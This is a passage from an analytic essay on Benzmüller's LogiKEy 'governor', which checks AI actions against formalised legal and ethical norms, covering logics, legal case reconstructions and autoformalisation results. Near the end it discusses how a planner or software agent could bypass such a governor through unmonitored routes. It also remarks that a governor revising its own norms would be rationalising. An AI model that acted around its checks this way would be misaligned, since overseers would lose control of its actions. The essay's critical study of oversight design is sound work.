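A standard objection to using HOL is that it is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every formula, in finitely many steps, whether it is valid. A governor based on HOL might therefore search forever.

Benzmüller and colleagues reply that users rarely need the whole of HOL. System E without quantifiers is decidable, and an embedding can translate decidable problems of some simpler logics into decidable fragments of HOL, where specialised solvers can handle them. The data example quantifies over data and people, but the file declares only two of each, so one could list all the cases. Greater expressive power can also make proofs shorter. The logician George Boolos described an inference whose proof in certain first-order systems would have more steps than anyone could write down in this universe. Benzmüller and colleagues report in their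 chapter on teaching logic that provers can prove it in milliseconds once a person supplies a single higher-order definition.

These replies make undecidability less worrying, but they do not guarantee an answer in time. A timeout means only that the prover found no proof within the limit. In the data example, the provers also looked for a contradiction in the system E version and timed out. That alone would not show whether the norms and facts are consistent, but Nitpick's model shows that they are.

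A governor that treated a time-out as permission could let a violation through because its proof was hard to find. It would be safer to allow an action only when a model finder produces a situation in which all the norms and facts hold and the action is not forbidden. But such a result shows only that the theory does not forbid the action. Nitpick also searches only finite models, so it cannot find a model for a logic of time and agency that Benzmüller mentions, which has only infinite ones. If neither the prover nor the model finder gives an answer, the designers need a default. Blocking seems the obvious choice for an upload, but blocking an erasure would prolong a violation.

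### Many logics or one

A change of logic turned the data example from a contradiction into sensible advice. In *Many Logics, One Methodology*, Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) argue more generally for the freedom to change logics. They warn against "logical imperialism", the rigid adoption of one foundational logic for large bodies of formal work, because its assumptions become invisible to later users. Their example is the convention that 1/0 = 0. It simplifies automated proofs by removing the exception for zero from rules about division, but it also yields the theorem that every division by zero equals the same number. They accept such conventions as long as users can see and revise them, but worry that future users and AI systems will mistake these conventions for neutral mathematics. In a governor, the ban on conflicting duties could become another invisible assumption.

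Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto consider the philosopher Edward Zalta's *Principia Logico-Metaphysica* the strongest opposing case. Zalta's system aims to be a single foundation rich enough for both mathematics and metaphysics. If it succeeds, everyone can share one language without having to negotiate over logics. The three reply that such a rich system carries many commitments, and that researchers who reject some of them would have to work against it. They also point out that when Kirchner embedded Zalta's system in HOL, the work exposed a known paradox that had returned unnoticed, and the system was then corrected.

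LogiKEy interprets every logic in classical HOL, so a critic could object that it has a single foundation too. Its defenders say they chose HOL for practical reasons and could replace it. Benzmüller has moved some of the work on Gödel's argument to Lean, which is based on a different logic. Still, most LogiKEy work uses HOL, so in practice its users compare logics from a classical standpoint.

Benzmüller and colleagues concede that large projects must eventually commit to a foundation, and that a single well-understood one may be best in many industrial settings. This probably applies to a governor in use. Designers can compare many logics, but they should settle on one, and on a ranking of competing reasons, before the governor checks any proposed action.

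## How close is the method to governing a real AI system?

Once designers have chosen a logic, a prover can show that a verdict follows from the norms and facts in the governor. The proof is of little use if the norms misstate the law, the facts are false, or the planner can act before the verdict is ready. Benzmüller's group has worked mostly on the norms. It has written much less about where the facts come from, and its work on a running governor consists of plans and small demonstrations.

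### Vague words in precise rules

A traffic law may require drivers to take due care, but what counts as due care is different outside a school than on an empty motorway. Lawyers call this vagueness open texture. Legislators often leave terms open on purpose, so that courts can fit them to cases nobody foresaw. Anyone who turns such a law into formulas has to state what follows from "due care", and so makes a choice that the legislator had left to the courts.

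In the LogiKEy paper, Benzmüller and colleagues concede that their method does not remove this problem, but they argue that it helps experts work on it. Lawyers, ethicists, logicians and people from the field write down one reading of a term, let the prover derive its consequences, and revise the reading if they cannot accept a consequence. Students in the group's courses have started working on the German road traffic act. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had already used the procedure on the philosopher E. J. Lowe's argument for God's existence, trying out readings of "necessary being" and "concrete being" until they could verify the argument.

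That precedent is less reassuring than it looks. Lowe's interpreters could tell when a reading worked because they wanted a valid argument, but the parties to a legal dispute want opposite results. The experts also explore the possible readings and fix one in advance. If a delivery robot later meets a situation they never discussed, its governor will apply that reading, with no court to adapt it.

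### Two claims to one fox

*Modelling Value-Oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld, 2024) rebuilds *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case, in Isabelle. Post was hunting a fox with hounds on public land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Both men claimed the fox, so the court had to decide what it takes to "possess" a wild animal, an open-textured word. It found for Pierson.

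They started from a theory by Lomfeld, which treats legal rules as ways of settling conflicts between values. It arranges four basic values on two axes, with freedom opposite security and utility opposite equality. Eight more concrete principles lie between these poles. Stability, for instance, lies between security and utility, and free will between freedom and utility. The theory does not rank the principles once and for all. Each legal rule ranks some of them under certain conditions. If *A* ≺ *B* means that *B* outweighs *A*, a rule has the form

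(*E*₁ ∧ *E*₂) → (*A* ≺ *B*).

For example, if a pandemic breaks out and voluntary restrictions fail, health security outweighs freedom of movement. The ranking needs no numerical weights. In the logic, *A* ≺ *B* means roughly that for every situation that honours *A*, some situation that honours *B* is at least as good.

The rule for the fox is that when someone takes a wild animal, stability for one party outweighs free will for the other. Clear physical possession creates legal certainty, which counts for more than a mere wish to possess. The proof then runs as follows:

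1. The fox was roaming free, so this is a case of taking a wild animal.
2. By the rule, stability for Pierson outweighs free will for Post. If a good outcome could honour Post's will, a good outcome could also honour stability for Pierson.
3. Post pursued the fox and so intended to have it. In the better outcomes, the court rules for Post exactly when it is possible to honour Post's will.
4. Pierson caught the fox and so possessed it. In the better outcomes, the court rules for Pierson exactly when it is possible to honour stability for Pierson.
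5. The court must rule for one of them, so one of the two principles can be honoured.
6. By step 2, stability for Pierson can be honoured in either case.
7. By step 4, the court rules for Pierson in all the better outcomes, which the logic treats as a recommendation to do so.

Isabelle's automatic provers found a proof from these premises, and Nitpick found a model that shows the premises to be consistent.

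The three then built a case for Post. His side could argue that a fox that a professional hunter is vigorously chasing with hounds no longer roams free and is already in the hunter's possession, or nearly so, and the rule about wild animals therefore does not apply. Under the rule that replaces it, efficiency and free will together outweigh stability in hunting, because foxes damage farms and the public gains when hunters kill them. The dissenting opinion in 1805 had argued similarly. From these premises, the provers confirmed a ruling for Post.

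### Prediction or reconstruction

Benzmüller and colleagues write that their model enabled them to "successfully predict" the outcomes of cases and, to some extent, to justify them. "Reconstruct" seems more accurate than "predict", because the result of *Pierson v. Post* has been known for two centuries and the model's rule for deciding it restates the majority's reasoning. The team developed the definition that links rulings to values, used in steps 3 and 4, over many rounds of testing on the same animal cases. Lomfeld, whose theory the team was encoding, also judged whether the encoding was adequate.

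Their other full example has the same weakness. In *Conti v. ASPCA*, an animal welfare society reclaimed an escaped parrot called Chester from the man who had caught it. The court held that for domestic animals the owner's continuing responsibility and reliance outweigh the finder's possession. The encoded rule for domestic animals states that same preference, so the proof only derives a result the team had already written into the rules. Still, one consistent set of general rules favours the captor in one dispute and the owner in the other, which a carelessly written set might fail to do. To test prediction, the team would have to freeze the rules and try them on cases they hadn't used to write them. The rules would probably need more structure first. They use plain "if … then" and many simple yes-or-no facts, and the team acknowledges that realistic cases require ways to handle exceptions,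 overruling and contradictions.

The pair of proofs about the fox may be the more useful result. Both are valid, so they don't settle who should win, but they show that the parties disagree about whether a hunted fox roams free and whether the public benefit of hunting counts. A lawyer or regulator can use that information, but an AI system's governor can't act on it until somebody has chosen between the two sets of premises.

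### Who ranks the values?

The 2020 manifesto leaves the choice of norms to regulating bodies, and the LogiKEy paper describes the mixed team of experts who would write them down. The paper also uses the example of a smart home, designed by Liao and others, in which several stakeholders bring their own norms. When the norms conflict, a program compares the arguments for each side, looks for an agreement and explains the result. Someone still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder and which arguments defeat which.

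Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that there is no clear method for handling conflicts of norms in AI, apart from choosing at random or arbitrarily. Someone programming a rescue robot could tell it to save the larger group, or to give each person an equal chance of rescue regardless of group size. A respectable ethical theory supports each instruction, but the two instructions contradict each other. Spiegel concludes that formalising the existing theories will not help and that ethics first needs a new, unified theory of norms.

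The best reply is that courts and legislatures regularly settle conflicts of norms without a unified theory, because they have the authority to do so and procedures for challenging the result. A governor that checks data transfers can apply those settlements. LogiKEy suits this arrangement because it lets different theories and rankings coexist until an authority picks one. The reply is weaker where the law is silent or leaves room for conscience, as it may in hospital triage. Doctors who disagree about a hard case will decide it differently, whereas a widely used governor would apply the same ranking everywhere, along with any mistake in it.

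Few regulators can read higher-order logic, so they would have to rely on an engineer's word that the formulas they approve mean the same as the law.

### From sentences to formulas

Experts have written LogiKEy's theories largely by hand, and this kind of work accounts for much of the effort that symbolic systems require. The 2024 article divides the work among logic theorists, logic engineers, knowledge engineers and specialists in the relevant field. Language models might take over some of this work. In his 2025 chapter, Benzmüller sees great potential in autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal language, if it succeeds.

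Farjami, who had worked with Benzmüller on the embeddings of deontic logic, tested the idea with Redondi and Valentino in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026). They collected 103 short arguments, 47 of them from bioethics. Each has premises, a conclusion and an explanation meant to connect them. A language model translates all three into a chosen logic. Isabelle checks the syntax, looks for contradictions and tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the language model receives the failed step and rewrites the explanation, up to three times.

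The team compared two language models and four logics: first-order logic, which has no built-in notion of duty; KD, also called standard deontic logic; system E; and Carmo and Jones's logic. Each percentage is the share of arguments that ended with a provable explanation.

| Logic | GPT-4o, all cases | DeepSeek, all cases | GPT-4o, bioethics | DeepSeek, bioethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.81% | 42.72% | 12.77% | 14.89% |
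| KD | 77.67% | 76.70% | 76.60% | 68.09% |
| System E | 51.46% | 60.19% | 38.30% | 53.19% |
| Carmo and Jones | 74.76% | 61.17% | 82.98% | 65.96% |

The gap between first-order logic and the other logics in bioethics supports LogiKEy's approach of allowing the logic to be changed. KD's overall score of 77.67%, the best in the comparison, is a weaker argument for using KD. With GPT-4o, KD solved three more cases than Carmo and Jones's logic overall but three fewer in bioethics. KD also produced a contradiction in the example of unlawfully processed data, so a governor built on it could fail as soon as someone broke a rule. The comparison may not reveal this weakness because none of the dataset's categories is devoted to broken duties.

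In this study, success means that Isabelle could derive the conclusion from the premises and the final explanation. It does not mean that the conclusion is morally right, and Farjami and colleagues don't claim that it is. In one example, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple life-saving treatment, and the conclusion to be proved is that you ought to give it. The original explanation was that the refusal is not an autonomous decision, so the reason to treat remains. Isabelle could not derive "you ought to treat" from "a reason to treat". With Carmo and Jones's logic, GPT-4o added that when a refusal is not autonomous, the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence, and the proof succeeded. With KD, the model added a similar statement, but the proof still failed.

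Many doctors would accept the added sentence, but the moral conclusion depends on it, and the language model added it to complete the proof. The same procedure could supply a premise for leaving the patient alone. Such revision is useful while people are drafting a theory, because it exposes unstated assumptions for them to accept or reject. A governor that revised its own norms while assessing an action would be rationalising. However, at least 40% of the successful explanations with KD and GPT-4o needed no revision, since the average was 0.60 revisions per successful explanation.

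Even those proofs don't show that the formulas mean the same as the original sentences. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 81 papers, distinguishes between the goal of a translation and the test for it. A translation should have the same meaning as the original, by some stated standard. No program can check that directly, so researchers use a computable test instead, such as whether a prover accepts the result. A mistranslated rule can pass that test. If "unless the person has consented" becomes "unless someone has consented", the formula is well formed and the proofs still succeed, but one resident of a smart home could now consent for everyone. Test questions with known answers would catch some of these errors, if a lawyer thinks of the right questions.

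Both language models in the study date from the GPT-4o generation and have since been replaced by far stronger ones. Current models would probably make fewer of the syntax errors that caused up to 19.4% of DeepSeek's attempts to fail. But a higher success rate still wouldn't measure whether a model's output means the same as its input.

*Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, would avoid translating rules into formal logic. It argues that language models can reason directly with an organisation's rules as people wrote them, and record which rules they consulted and how they applied them. This would take far less work, and it would leave the meaning of open-textured words unsettled until a case arises. But the record is a language model's account of its own reasoning, and no prover checks that the verdict follows from the rules.

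### What the governor is told

In the experiments on data protection and wild animals, people typed the facts into Isabelle. They stated that the company had processed Peter's data unlawfully and that Pierson had caught the fox. The experiments do not test how reliable a working governor's input data would be.

Spiegel makes this point against Arkin's governor for armed robots. The laws of war protect civilians unless they take part in the fighting. In many wars fighters wear no uniform, and even people struggle to tell them from civilians. A robot has to classify the person in front of it before any rule about civilians or combatants can apply, so the governor's rules cannot prevent the most dangerous mistake, which is misclassifying that person. The objection also applies to Benzmüller's design, though Spiegel does not direct it at him and calls his manifesto with Lomfeld promising in the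 same essay.

A defender can answer that every design depends on classification. A robot without a governor would make the same mistake, and nobody could see which classification led to the shot. A governor at least records the facts it relied on. Its theory can also forbid the robot to fire unless it has positively identified a combatant, so the robot holds fire when in doubt. Spiegel grants that in some areas, such as radiology, intelligent systems already classify better than most experts.

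This answer works best where the missing fact is a plain one, such as the presence of a tumour. "Taking part in hostilities" is an open-textured legal term, like "roaming free", so a network that applies it is interpreting the law before the case reaches the governor. The burden-of-proof rule also needs a threshold for "positively identified". If an overconfident network makes a false identification, the governor will receive it as an established fact, and the proof that permits the shot will still be logically valid. Designers could narrow the gap by having the network report only simple observations, such as a raised rifle, and leaving the legal classification to the theory. But experts would then have to specify which observations are enough, which raises the problem of open texture again.

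### From proof assistant to working governor

Benzmüller's 2025 chapter still presents the governor as a proposal, describing the architecture and referring to earlier work but reporting no trial on a running AI system. The 2024 article on legal values calls machines that can exchange reasons for their actions an "ambitious long-term goal".

The LogiKEy paper came closest to a demonstration with the data protection example. Benzmüller and colleagues say it shows that a machine can reason about broken norms at run time, and they call it a first step. They left deployment in cars, smart homes and social robots to future research. For that stage, they briefly instruct developers to choose an application and a governor architecture, load the theory and the reasoner, check offline that example questions get the expected answers at a reasonable speed, and then test the system in practice. They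 also suggest an intermediate step of giving ethical theories to simulated agents and watching how the agents behave.

How quickly a governor must decide depends on the action. In the data protection example, the file allowed the provers up to 20 seconds for a search. An upload can wait that long, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover almost 280 metres in that time. In the study by Farjami and colleagues, solved cases took between 50 and 109 seconds on average, depending on the model and logic, though a governor with a finished theory would not have to repeat the translation and revision each time. Benzmüller also lists slow searches through large data sets and solution spaces among the weaknesses of symbolic AI.

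Engineers can do some of the work at an earlier stage. The LogiKEy paper discusses research by Louise Dennis and others that uses formal verification to check whether an autonomous system, such as an unmanned civilian aircraft, makes decisions that comply with rules like the Rules of the Air. This suits systems whose decision procedure is explicit enough to analyse, so it is harder to apply to a large neural network.

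A correct verdict does not help if the planner can act without one. Security engineers call a component that every request must pass through a reference monitor, and they require it to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough to verify. Arkin's governor had a natural position between the control system and the weapon. A software agent that can write programs, send messages and call other services has many more routes to the outside world, and the governor would have to cover every route that could carry a critical action. LogiKEy's proofs concern norms and logics, so they cannot show that the surrounding software sends every critical action to the governor.

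A convincing trial would test all of this together. Developers would freeze the theory and let a planner propose actions in a realistic setting, while lawyers who had not seen the governor's verdicts judged the same actions. Developers would then report how many violations the governor missed, how many lawful actions it blocked, and how often it ran out of time.
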